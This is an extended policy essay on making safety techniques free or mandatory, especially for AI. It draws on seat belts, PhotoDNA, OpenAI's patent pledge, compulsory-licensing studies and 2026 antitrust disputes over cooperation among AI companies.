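Thirteen years after the United States required carmakers to fit seat belts, only about one person in nine wore one. The first state law on wearing them took effect in New York on December 1, 1984, and by 1990 use among drivers had reached 49%, according to figures quoted by Marist Poll. Volvo's American patent, granted in July 1962, would have expired in July 1979 under the 17-year term of the time. Even if Volvo had charged every carmaker a royalty, the royalties would have ended before most Americans started wearing belts.

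Bohlin found that seat belts reduced serious and fatal injuries among front-seat occupants by 68%. If that figure applied to all American cars, belts would have prevented about 7% of such injuries at the 1981 rate of use (0.11 × 0.68) and about 62% at the 2025 rate. The real difference between the two years is probably smaller, because the last people to start wearing belts may also be the most reckless drivers.

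Sweden's figures show that car design, as well as a law, can increase seat belt use. Before wearing belts became compulsory, Volvo had added a belt that retracted automatically and a "fasten seat belt" reminder. Bohlin estimated that the retracting belt raised use by 25% and the reminder by 64%. But Volvo's customers were unusually willing to wear belts, so drivers of other cars might have responded less.

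The free patent still helped. It let carmakers adopt the better design without negotiating, and it removed an objection that opponents of later seat belt rules could have raised, as opponents of the table saw rule did. But belts got into cars because of rules requiring carmakers to fit them, and laws requiring people to wear them did the most to get them used.

An AI developer could install a free filter but set it so loosely that it blocked almost nothing, or switch it off for its biggest customers. A regulator that made the filter free would still have to require developers to use it and check that they did.

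### PhotoDNA, a free tool with a gatekeeper

Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which helps online services find known images of child sexual abuse, is free to organizations that Microsoft approves. Microsoft developed it in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, and donated it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organization that collects reports of such images.

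PhotoDNA converts a picture to black and white, resizes it and divides it into a grid. It measures how brightness changes within each square and turns the results into a hash. Unlike the hash in signed metadata, this one stays similar if someone slightly alters the picture. A service can therefore compare each upload with a list of hashes of known illegal images without storing the images. Facebook began using PhotoDNA in 2011, and in 2015 Microsoft introduced an online version that smaller companies could use without running the software on their own computers.

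PhotoDNA is free, but Microsoft decides who can use it and has kept the details confidential, partly so that offenders can't use them to avoid detection. This secrecy also makes outside testing harder. In 2021 the researcher Anish Athalye trained a neural network to turn PhotoDNA hashes back into rough but recognizable thumbnails, although Microsoft had described the hashes as irreversible. Facebook, by contrast, published the code of its own image-matching tool, PDQ, in 2019.

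Microsoft lost little by giving away its tool for detecting child abuse images because it doesn't compete with other companies on how well it detects them. The laboratory does compete on safety, so it would lose much more by giving away its training method.

### OpenAI's patent pledge

OpenAI competes with the companies that might use its patents. In February 2025 it published *Our approach to patents*, a short pledge that in substance promises to use its patents only defensively. The promise applies "so long as a party does not threaten or assert a claim" against OpenAI, start a proceeding against it, help someone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

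The pledge does not limit "a claim" to patent claims. One of the four rivals might build its next model with a safety method that OpenAI has patented, then sue OpenAI for breaking a contract or hiring away its engineers. OpenAI could argue that the rival has lost the pledge's protection. It could argue the same if the rival helped a newspaper with a copyright suit against OpenAI.

The condition about harm is even broader. A rival that wins customers from OpenAI harms it in the ordinary sense of the word. A court would probably choose a narrower meaning, since otherwise the promise would be useless to the competitors most likely to need it, but the rival might have to go through a lawsuit to find out.

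The pledge also doesn't define defensive use, list the patents it covers, or commit OpenAI to keeping it in force. Nothing in it would bind a company that bought the patents. And like a patent license, it leaves out the know-how.

The pledge still has some legal value. American courts can stop a company from going back on a public promise if someone has reasonably relied on it. A rival that used a patented method because of the pledge, and had never threatened or sued OpenAI, would have a fairly good defense against a surprise patent suit. That defense would be weaker if OpenAI first withdrew the pledge and gave the rival time to switch methods.

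Under a mandate, the rival could not switch to another method. Before suing OpenAI over anything, it would have to consider whether it might lose the right to use a method the law required. A regulator that planned to rely on a pledge should ask for a list of patents, a commitment that lasts as long as the mandate and binds later owners, and no exceptions except for users that sue the owner over patents on the same technique. SawStop's offer to free one patent, and only when the table saw rule took effect, would not have met these conditions either.

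### A license that spreads safety conditions

License conditions can also serve the public rather than the owner. In *A Viral License for AI Safety*, Vendrov and Kozak propose a license that would let anyone use a piece of AI code or a trained model for free in return for following safety rules. They base it on the GNU General Public License (GPL), which the programmer Richard Stallman wrote for free software. Anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code must release the whole program on the same terms. People call the license viral because anyone who distributes a program built on that one must do the same.

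In the AI version, developers would pass on a duty to be careful. The license could require an outside audit, a fixed list of safety practices, or a review by independent researchers before a model's release. A committee of experts could decide whether a developer had broken the terms, and the license's owner could sue. Vendrov and Kozak also consider a clause that would apply later versions of the license to older code, because researchers have not yet invented many of the safety measures that developers may need.

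A commenter on the proposal objected that large companies avoid GPL code and write their own replacements. Vendrov and Kozak's defenders replied that the GPL threatens a company's ability to sell proprietary software, whereas an AI safety license would let the company keep its profits. That makes the license less frightening, but a company would still give an outside committee some control over its products. A company with good engineers could also avoid the conditions by writing its own version of the code, which copyright allows.

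The license therefore makes more sense for code that developers badly want, such as a powerful model that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train again. It is a poor way to distribute a safety filter, because the least careful developers need the filter most and extra duties would give them another reason to refuse it.

### Paying for the next method

The main economic objection to making safety techniques free is that nobody will pay to develop the next one. If a laboratory spends $200 million on a technique and its rivals get it for nothing, the laboratory has paid for their safety as well as its own and gained no advantage over them.

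Bostrom lists several reasons why companies would still do some research. Doing their own research helps them understand other people's. The company that invents a technique has a head start while others copy it, and may sell another product that the technique makes more valuable. Bostrom concludes that a company choosing to be more open would probably speed up progress. He finds the effect of a general rule requiring openness uncertain, because it would also reduce what every company could expect to earn from its inventions.

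A government can pay the inventor instead. In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a way to set the price:

1. The government invites companies to bid for a patent in a sealed auction.
2. It uses the bids to estimate what the patent is worth to a private owner, and adds a markup because inventions are usually worth more to the public than to their owners.
3. It offers the inventor that amount. If the inventor accepts, the government normally puts the patent in the public domain.
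4. In a few cases, chosen at random, the highest bidder gets the patent and has to pay for it. Companies therefore have a reason to bid what they think it is worth.

For an AI safety technique, the auction should take place before anyone expects a mandate. In the earlier example, a filter is worth at most $30 million a year to a developer that can choose another one, so it is worth up to $360 million to four rivals over three years. If the law required that filter and each rival would pay almost $1 billion a year to stay in business, it would be worth nearly $12 billion to them. Announcing the mandate first would therefore raise the price the government had to pay by a factor of about 33.

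The random sales could also put the technique back under one company's control, because a rival that won the patent could refuse to license the others. The government could require the winner to license everyone, but then companies would bid less and the auction would no longer show the patent's full value.

Secret methods are even harder to auction, because bidders can't value a method they haven't seen, and a bidder that has seen it may no longer need to buy it. France solved a similar problem in 1839, when it bought Louis Daguerre's photographic process. Daguerre showed the process to the scientist François Arago, who vouched for it to the legislature. The government granted pensions to Daguerre and the son of his late partner, Nicéphore Niépce, then published the instructions. A trusted examiner could inspect the laboratory's method in the same way, but setting its price would still be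 largely a matter of judgment.

A prize lets the government set the price in advance. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. John Harrison's watch met the target on a voyage to Jamaica that began in 1761, but the officials in charge doubted the result. They later refused to pay the first half until he had explained how the watch worked, and the second half until other makers could copy it. Harrison was 80 when Parliament paid him most of the remainder.

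The Board of Longitude treated John Harrison badly, but it was sensible to demand copies of his marine timekeeper before paying him the full prize. A prize for an AI technique could withhold part of the money until two other developers had made the technique work, which would give the winner a reason to share its know-how. A prize also needs a target that judges can measure. They can test whether a watermark survives cropping, but they cannot yet test whether a method prevents deception.

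Where nobody can define the target, the government can fund the research and make the results free from the start. Vattenfall's work on seat belts shows that a public body can solve a safety problem that manufacturers have ignored. AI safety research is harder to do outside the AI companies, since some of it requires access to the most powerful models, which those companies own.

A government could fund any of these schemes at no cost to taxpayers by charging every large developer a fee based on its revenue. Unlike a royalty, the fee would be the same whether or not the developer used the technique, so no developer could lower its fee by being less safe.

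### When publication helps rivals and attackers

Bostrom approved of openness about safety only if it didn't spill over into other areas, and it sometimes does. Developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, partly to make the models less harmful, but this training also makes them more useful. In 2022, OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

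If a laboratory published a safety method, the method might make rivals' models safer but also help those rivals catch up. Suppose the laboratory has a nine-month lead and needs six months to test the controls on its next system. If publication cuts the lead to four months, the laboratory can no longer finish the tests without being overtaken. Whether the public gains depends on how much safer the method makes the rivals' current models, and nobody can reliably calculate that in advance.

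Publishing a filter also removes some of the protection it provides, because attackers can test against their own copy. A developer can block an account after 50 suspicious requests, but someone with a copy of the filter can try a million variations without being blocked, then use only the one that works.

However, a technique can be free but not public, like PhotoDNA. A regulator could give the laboratory's filter to every developer that has to use it, under a contract that forbids sharing it, and let independent researchers test it on secure computers. Some risk would remain, because five companies are more likely than one to leak a secret. If a method mainly improves capabilities, it may be better not to share it at all.

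### The green patents that companies freed

Even a technique that is safe to publish may not spread. In January 2008, IBM, Nokia, Sony and the office equipment company Pitney Bowes started the Eco-Patent Commons with a business association. Members promised to let anyone use certain patents on environmentally friendly inventions for free. The project had covered 248 patents on 94 inventions by the time it ended in 2016.

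In *Green Technology Diffusion* (2018), Jorge Contreras, Bronwyn Hall and Christian Helmers compared the freed patents with similar patents that companies had kept, using citations in later patents to measure whether other inventors had built on them. They found that joining the commons had not increased the spread of the inventions. They also surveyed the participating companies and found that the project had no good way to track who used the patents and did little to help users put the inventions into practice.

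Citations are an imperfect measure of use, since a factory can use an invention for years without applying for a patent. The companies also chose which patents to give away, and they had little reason to choose their most valuable ones. No law required anyone to use the inventions, so the study can't show what would happen if a government made a technique both free and compulsory.

A mandate would give the laboratory's rivals a strong reason to use its patent, but it would not give them practical help in using it, which the commons also failed to provide. A government that buys the patent should therefore also buy several months of the laboratory's engineers' time in the same contract.

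## The case against any mandate

A government that buys a safety method, or orders developers to license it, gains little if it has chosen the wrong one. Opponents of mandates doubt that officials can choose well, and they expect companies that sell safety methods to influence the choice. They also think pressure from lawsuits, insurers and customers would lead developers to adopt a good method without a mandate.

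### Rules that outlast their techniques

American headlights show how long a rule can preserve an old technique. From 1940 state rules, and later a federal one, required sealed-beam headlights, in which the bulb, reflector and lens form a single unit of a standard size. These were better than the lamps of the 1930s, which let in dirt and grew dim. European carmakers later moved to brighter halogen bulbs, but the federal rule didn't allow replaceable bulbs until 1983. In 2013 Toyota asked the road safety agency to allow headlights that dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle an oncoming driver, and the agency agreed in 2022.

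AI changes much faster than saws do. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software task an AI system can complete alone doubles about every four months. CPSC wanted to give saw manufacturers 36 months to comply with its rule. If the trend continued for that long, task length would double nine times, from ten minutes, say, to about 85 hours. A safety method chosen for models at the start of that period might not work on models at the end.

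Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now favors regulation but once accepted much of this argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei thought a law written in 2023 or 2024 might well impose pointless duties and miss the main dangers, so Anthropic at first supported only disclosure rules. He now wants mandatory outside testing, and he wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. Developers would still choose their own safety techniques under these rules.

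David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, rejects even this. According to Fortune (2026), he called such a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licenses. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China imposed no such delay on its companies.

### Who asks for the rule

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, a process now known as regulatory capture. Suppose a mandate would bring the laboratory $400 million a year in royalties. If spending $20 million on lobbying made the mandate ten percentage points more likely, the laboratory's expected royalties would rise by $40 million in the first year. The hospitals and banks that ultimately paid the royalties would each lose too little to justify hiring a lobbyist. The laboratory could sway officials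 without lying, because its engineers know the method best and officials would rely on them, much as CPSC relied on SawStop's data.

Companies that own an older technique can use safety rules to keep out a newer one. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many American states adopt as law. In 1980 it considered approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside a building. Steel conduit manufacturers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law.

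Critics accuse the leading AI companies of wanting rules that only they can afford to follow. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares this to letting brand-name drug makers design an approval process too expensive for generic competitors.

Fixed costs alone can favor large developers over small ones. If licenses, audits and extra staff cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $30 million would spend a third. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence from a related market. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15% in the week after enforcement began in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and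 the market became 17% more concentrated. Both overall effects had faded by the end of the year, though the effect on advertising suppliers lasted.

### Thorn and Europe's scanning proposal

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let courts or independent authorities order online services to search for child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. Thorn, an American nonprofit that campaigns against child abuse, was among the law's supporters. It also sells Safer, a program platforms can use to find such material.

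Balkan Insight reported in 2023 that Thorn had close access to the Commission as it prepared the law. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, later criticized how Europol, the EU's police agency, handled an official's move to Thorn.

The proposal let providers use any technology that met the law's requirements, and a new EU center would offer them tools free of charge, so Thorn would not have had a monopoly. But the proposal covered new images and attempts to groom children as well as images already known to the police. Microsoft's free PhotoDNA can find only known images, so platforms would have needed other software to detect the rest. Thorn was one of relatively few organizations offering such software. It therefore stood to gain from a larger market, even though the proposal did not require its product.

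Many opponents of the EU proposal objected to any scanning of private messages, whoever supplied the software. Thorn's commercial interest was not the main reason the proposal ran into trouble. In November 2025 the EU's member governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning.

### Lawsuits, insurers and customers

Courts can push companies to adopt a safety technique that no regulator has required. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. A working radio would have warned the crews, but few tug owners supplied one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner responsible anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

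Hand later described carelessness as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose the laboratory's method would reduce a rival's yearly chance of causing a $2 billion accident from 5% to 0.05%:

(0.05 − 0.0005) × $2 billion = $99 million

By this test, a rival would be careless to refuse a license at $50 million a year but not at $150 million. Liability, unlike a mandate, therefore gives the laboratory a reason to keep its price below the cost of the harm its method prevents.

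Table saws are a less encouraging example. In 2010 a jury in Boston awarded Carlos Osorio $1.5 million for a hand injury from a Ryobi saw that had no brake, and an appeals court upheld the award the next year. Most manufacturers still didn't add brakes, and SawStop's patents kept Bosch's alternative off the American market. A court can hold a manufacturer liable for leaving out a safety device even when patent law prevents the manufacturer from selling one.

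Insurers can act before an accident. Frederick Grinnell patented an improved automatic sprinkler in 1881, and insurance companies owned by New England mill owners charged less to mills that installed sprinklers. The technique spread even though it was privately owned. If an insurer expected the laboratory's method to prevent $30 million a year in claims against a rival, it could offer the rival a discount of nearly that much, and the rival could spend the savings on a license.

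But mill insurers had records of many fires, and AI insurers have no comparable record of serious accidents. Some insurers prefer not to cover the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

Customers and employees also have some influence over which safeguards developers adopt. A hospital can refuse to buy a model unless its developer uses a particular safeguard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. He also expects rivals to adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and is describing his own company's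 influence, and he accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies away from such practices.

### The request for an antitrust waiver

Voluntary sharing depends partly on whether rivals may lawfully cooperate, which became a public dispute in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Because some of this might break antitrust law, he asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" the cooperation through a standards body or by issuing waivers (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

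Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also proposed a standards body, in the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Such a body could ask for patent disclosures and licensing promises, as existing standards bodies do. Under a 2004 statute, American courts weigh the benefits of a standards body's work against its harms, and a body that has notified the government owes only actual damages rather than triple damages. The statute doesn't give the same protection to the companies that take part. Members can use a standards body against a competitor, as the vote on plastic conduit showed.

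Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI systems to businesses and governments, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them. He cites American credit rating agencies. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three of them official status without publishing criteria for others to qualify, and 25 years later there were still three. Those three gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez leaves out that the commission had admitted four more agencies, which disappeared through mergers, but he is right to criticize the missing criteria. Congress created a formal registration process in 2006.

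The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had accused SawStop of using rulemaking against competitors, made a similar argument about AI. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought the regulations would protect established companies from new competitors. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion, and he didn't name Anthropic. The Trump administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline.

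OpenAI saw no need for a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on September 15 that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He compared this to airlines, which may share sensitive information to prevent accidents.

These critics were not discussing a duty to license a particular safety technique. The five principles for legislation that Amodei published in November cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators (outsiders with access like an employee's), limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of development. Capture is still possible if the companies that write such rules choose ones they already meet. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

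### S. 5105, the Senate's narrow exemption

In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced S. 5105, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). This permission is much narrower than permission to slow development together, but it might let companies share some safety methods, such as ways to detect a model escaping its developer's control.

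In September, Claims Journal cited an unnamed source who said the bill had become part of the annual defense bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) also reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December, so the exemption was not yet law and could still be removed.

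The White House preferred a voluntary approach. In October it created a "Super Intelligence Force", with Ferguson as a vice chair, to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### What rivals can already share

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", which means courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) and Felstead's later article on pauses explain how courts might treat various kinds of cooperation. The table applies his analysis.

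| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One company publishes its method or pauses on its own | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Companies exchange safety methods, test results or incident reports | Usually manageable under the rule of reason |
| Companies test each other's unreleased models | Less certain, because each learns what its competitors plan to sell |
| Each company lets the same auditor halt its work after a failed test | Considerable, because one company's failure can stop another's product |
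| Companies agree directly to pause together | High, because a court may treat the pause as an agreement to limit output |

The laboratory could therefore publish its training method or license it to all four rivals with little risk. It would be risky for the license to control what the rivals charged for their models, or for all five companies to agree on when to release them. For example, American carmakers agreed in 1955 to share their patents on pollution-control devices with each other for free. In 1969 the Justice Department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing and installing the devices, which would have left none of them with a reason to be first. The companies settled without admitting the allegation.

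A safety motive may not help in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who have no dealings with the companies, but a company's lawyers couldn't count on that.

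EU law is somewhat more flexible. It allows an agreement that restricts competition if the agreement promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. In a 2021 study in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield applied these rules to proposals for cooperation between AI companies. They found conflicts with competition law but thought companies could reduce many of them by designing the cooperation carefully.

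Felstead suggests that Congress extend an existing law on joint research, which already guarantees review under the rule of reason and limits damages but excludes agreements to restrict output. The Justice Department and the FTC could act sooner by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also argues that companies have more room to work together than one would think from the argument over a waiver.

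### The subscribers' lawsuit and the experts' answers

On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Sam Altman's response two days later as OpenAI's acceptance. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew the legal risk. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement, but they don't claim that the safety concerns are false.

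Publicly supporting a slowdown is not necessarily the same as agreeing to one, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case. But even a weak suit can discourage cooperation. Felstead had warned in June that a pause could lead to class actions and triple damages. The suit is less of a threat to companies that only share safety methods.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers to a question about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would still help. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another opposed an exemption but wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown that their own incentives didn't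 lead them to prevent the risks. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so their opinions are informed but not a representative sample.

### An interested owner can still be right

An owner's interest in a mandate is a reason to check the owner's evidence, but it doesn't make the technique ineffective. SawStop wanted customers, and its brake still stopped the blade when CPSC's staff tested it. Thorn's software should also be judged on its error rates. Suppose a service carries a billion pictures a day, of which 10,000 are illegal. A program that catches 90% of the illegal pictures and wrongly flags one legal picture in a thousand would find 9,000 illegal pictures and flag about a million legal ones. That would be a strong objection to compulsory scanning even if a charity gave the program away. If independent tests showed only ten false alarms a day, Thorn's income from selling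 the program would be a poor reason to reject it.

Regulators can also keep a rule and protect small companies by exempting them from its heaviest duties. The state AI laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that OpenAI supports, would require outside audits only of the top laboratories. But the exemption should depend partly on what a model can do, since a small company can also release a dangerous one.

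Voluntary adoption is weakest where the harm falls on outsiders, because a developer can't pay for damage far beyond its means. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is at most 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. If the laboratory's method would remove the risk for $500 million a year, the public benefit would be twenty times the cost, yet the developer would save money by refusing to buy it. An insurance policy with a $1 billion limit would change little, since the insurer would cover only the first $1 billion of damage.

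Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, strongly distrusts Amodei's plan for the industry but agrees with him that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom on safety. He wants public regulation to change those incentives and doesn't trust the companies to police themselves. A legal duty would also remove much of the antitrust problem. Felstead points out that if a statute required developers to stop at a specified danger level, companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring. The same would be true of five developers that adopted a safety method because the law required it, as long as they didn't also agree on prices.

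## Whether compelled licensing reduces invention

Exclusive rights let an inventor recover the cost of research by charging other companies to use the invention or keeping them from using it. The same rights can stop others from improving the invention or make improvements too expensive to attempt. Economists can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger, so they have studied cases where governments forced patent owners to license their patents.

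A forced license can affect research in three ways. The owner may do less research because it has lost control of its inventions. Other inventors may do more because they can build on the licensed inventions. Companies not subject to the license may cut back because they expect the same treatment. The evidence about owners and later inventors is fairly good. There is much less evidence about companies that expect to be next, and a permanent AI law would put every developer in that position.

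### German patents in American hands

A week before the First World War ended, Congress amended the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 to confiscate all enemy-owned patents in the United States. From 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed them to American companies at below-market rates. German firms had received 70% of American patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910, so American chemists gained access to the best work in the field.

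*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) used this episode to measure the effect on later inventors. It sorted 128,953 American chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow subclasses. In 336 of these, American companies had licensed at least one confiscated patent. Moser and Voena compared the change in patenting by American inventors in those subclasses with the change in the others. The comparison allows for tariffs and better universities, which helped American chemistry as a whole.

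Patenting by Americans rose by about 20% more in the licensed subclasses. American companies had chosen which patents to license, however, and might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena therefore looked at French inventors, who couldn't get these licenses, and found no increase in their patenting in the same subclasses. Moser and Voena also repeated the analysis using all the confiscated patents that companies could have licensed, whether or not anyone did, and still found an increase in American patenting.

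The strongest effects came eight or nine years after licensing began, because the patents didn't fully explain how to make the products. In a 1923 court case, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, could not make the gout drug cincophen from the confiscated patents. The German company BASF left critical information out of its patent application for the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia, and American companies took nearly a decade to replicate the process. Moser and Voena also found that a license held by the chemical company Du Pont increased its patenting about four times as much as a license held by another company did. This suggests that much of the gain came from learning to make the product.

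The laboratory's rivals already build advanced models, so they would probably learn faster than American dye makers did in 1919. But even a two-year delay could use up most of a safety method's useful life.

### The companies that lost their patents

In *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015) studied how the same confiscation affected inventors in Germany. They collected 79,591 German chemical patents from 1900 to 1930 in 212 fields. American companies had licensed German inventions in 101 of those fields.

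| Average yearly patents by German inventors, per field | Until 1918 | After 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| Fields with licensing | 10.77 | 16.49 |
| Fields without licensing | 5.05 | 5.54 |

Baten and colleagues estimated that licensing was associated with a 28% increase in patents, after allowing for patents by foreigners in the same fields. Some of the additional patents may have been defensive and of little value. German owners had to pay a fee that rose every year to keep a patent in force, so the researchers also counted only patents renewed for at least five years. Those increased by 17%.

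The fifty companies whose patents the Americans had licensed also increased their patenting in the affected fields, by 91% compared with other German companies. The license's effect was probably smaller, because the largest of these companies formed the IG Farben cartel at the end of 1924 and divided products among themselves. Excluding the years after 1924, the increase is 35%, which could be too low if companies took time to respond.

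Baten and colleagues think the threat of competition explains much of the increase in invention. A company without rivals gains little from a better product, since the new product mostly replaces sales of its old one. Once a rival can make the old product too, the company needs something new. The increase was largest in fields that had little competition before. The leading AI developers already compete hard, so added competition may increase their invention less.

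In azo dyes, however, German patenting fell from 28.79 to 24.17 patents a year. American companies licensed 436 patents in that field, more than in any other. Baten and colleagues attribute the fall to the end of wartime demand, which left dye makers with too much capacity. This is plausible, since the patents American companies most wanted were often for war-related chemicals.

The German companies also lost less than an AI developer would, because they kept their patents in Germany and the war had already cut them off from American customers. A forced license on an AI safety method would remove the owner's exclusive rights in its most important market. German inventors soon resumed patenting in the United States, which Moser and Voena took as a sign that compulsory licensing does limited harm when used once, in an emergency. They cautioned that measuring the long-run effect on owners' incentives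 would need more data.

### The Bell decree of 1956

AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran most of the American telephone network and made nearly all of the network's equipment. Bell's research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to break up this monopoly, but settled in 1956 for a decree that left the company intact. Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents for free, license later patents on reasonable terms, and stay out of businesses other than telecommunications.

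*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) examines whether other companies built on the freed inventions by counting how often their patents cited Bell's. It compares 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other companies, matched by publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. The two groups were cited at the same rate until 1954, when Bell offered to settle by licensing all its patents for reasonable royalties. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year on average, 17% more than the expected 0.115.

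Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. Their citations of Bell's patents rose by 32%, and those of larger and older companies by 6%. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1% to 6% of a product's net price, and a small company also had to negotiate with the largest private corporation in the world. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had licenses, so they gained nothing from the decree, and they didn't start citing Bell's patents more often. This suggests that the increase among other companies didn't happen because Bell's inventions had become more useful around 1955.

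Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in innovation in telecommunications, the industry the government had wanted to open up. The final version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) likewise reports a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. Competitors could use Bell's patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to, because Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Watzinger and Schnitzer later studied the 1984 breakup of the Bell System, which gave equipment makers independent customers, and found that innovation in telecommunications then increased.

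The laboratory's four rivals have customers of their own, so a license would be worth more to them than Bell's patents were to a telephone manufacturer. A small developer would gain less from a license if it had to rent computers from the laboratory or reach users through the laboratory's app store.

Bell built slightly less on its old inventions after the decree, but the drop was under a third of the increase among other companies. Bell Labs grew from 6,000 employees in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960. Bell was an unusual owner, however. Regulators let it earn a set return on its investments, which gave it little reason to cut research. It could also still charge for new patents, and 58% of the freed patents were in industries where it didn't compete. The decree is therefore good evidence that free access helps later inventors, but weak evidence about how an owner behaves when the law makes it supply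 its direct competitors.

### A hundred antitrust decrees

A *Wall Street Journal* editorial warned that new inventions might be lost because of the Bell settlement. Nine Harvard Business School students decided to test this claim. One of them, F. M. Scherer, later a prominent economist, recounts this in *The Political Economy of Patent Policy Reform in the United States* (2006).

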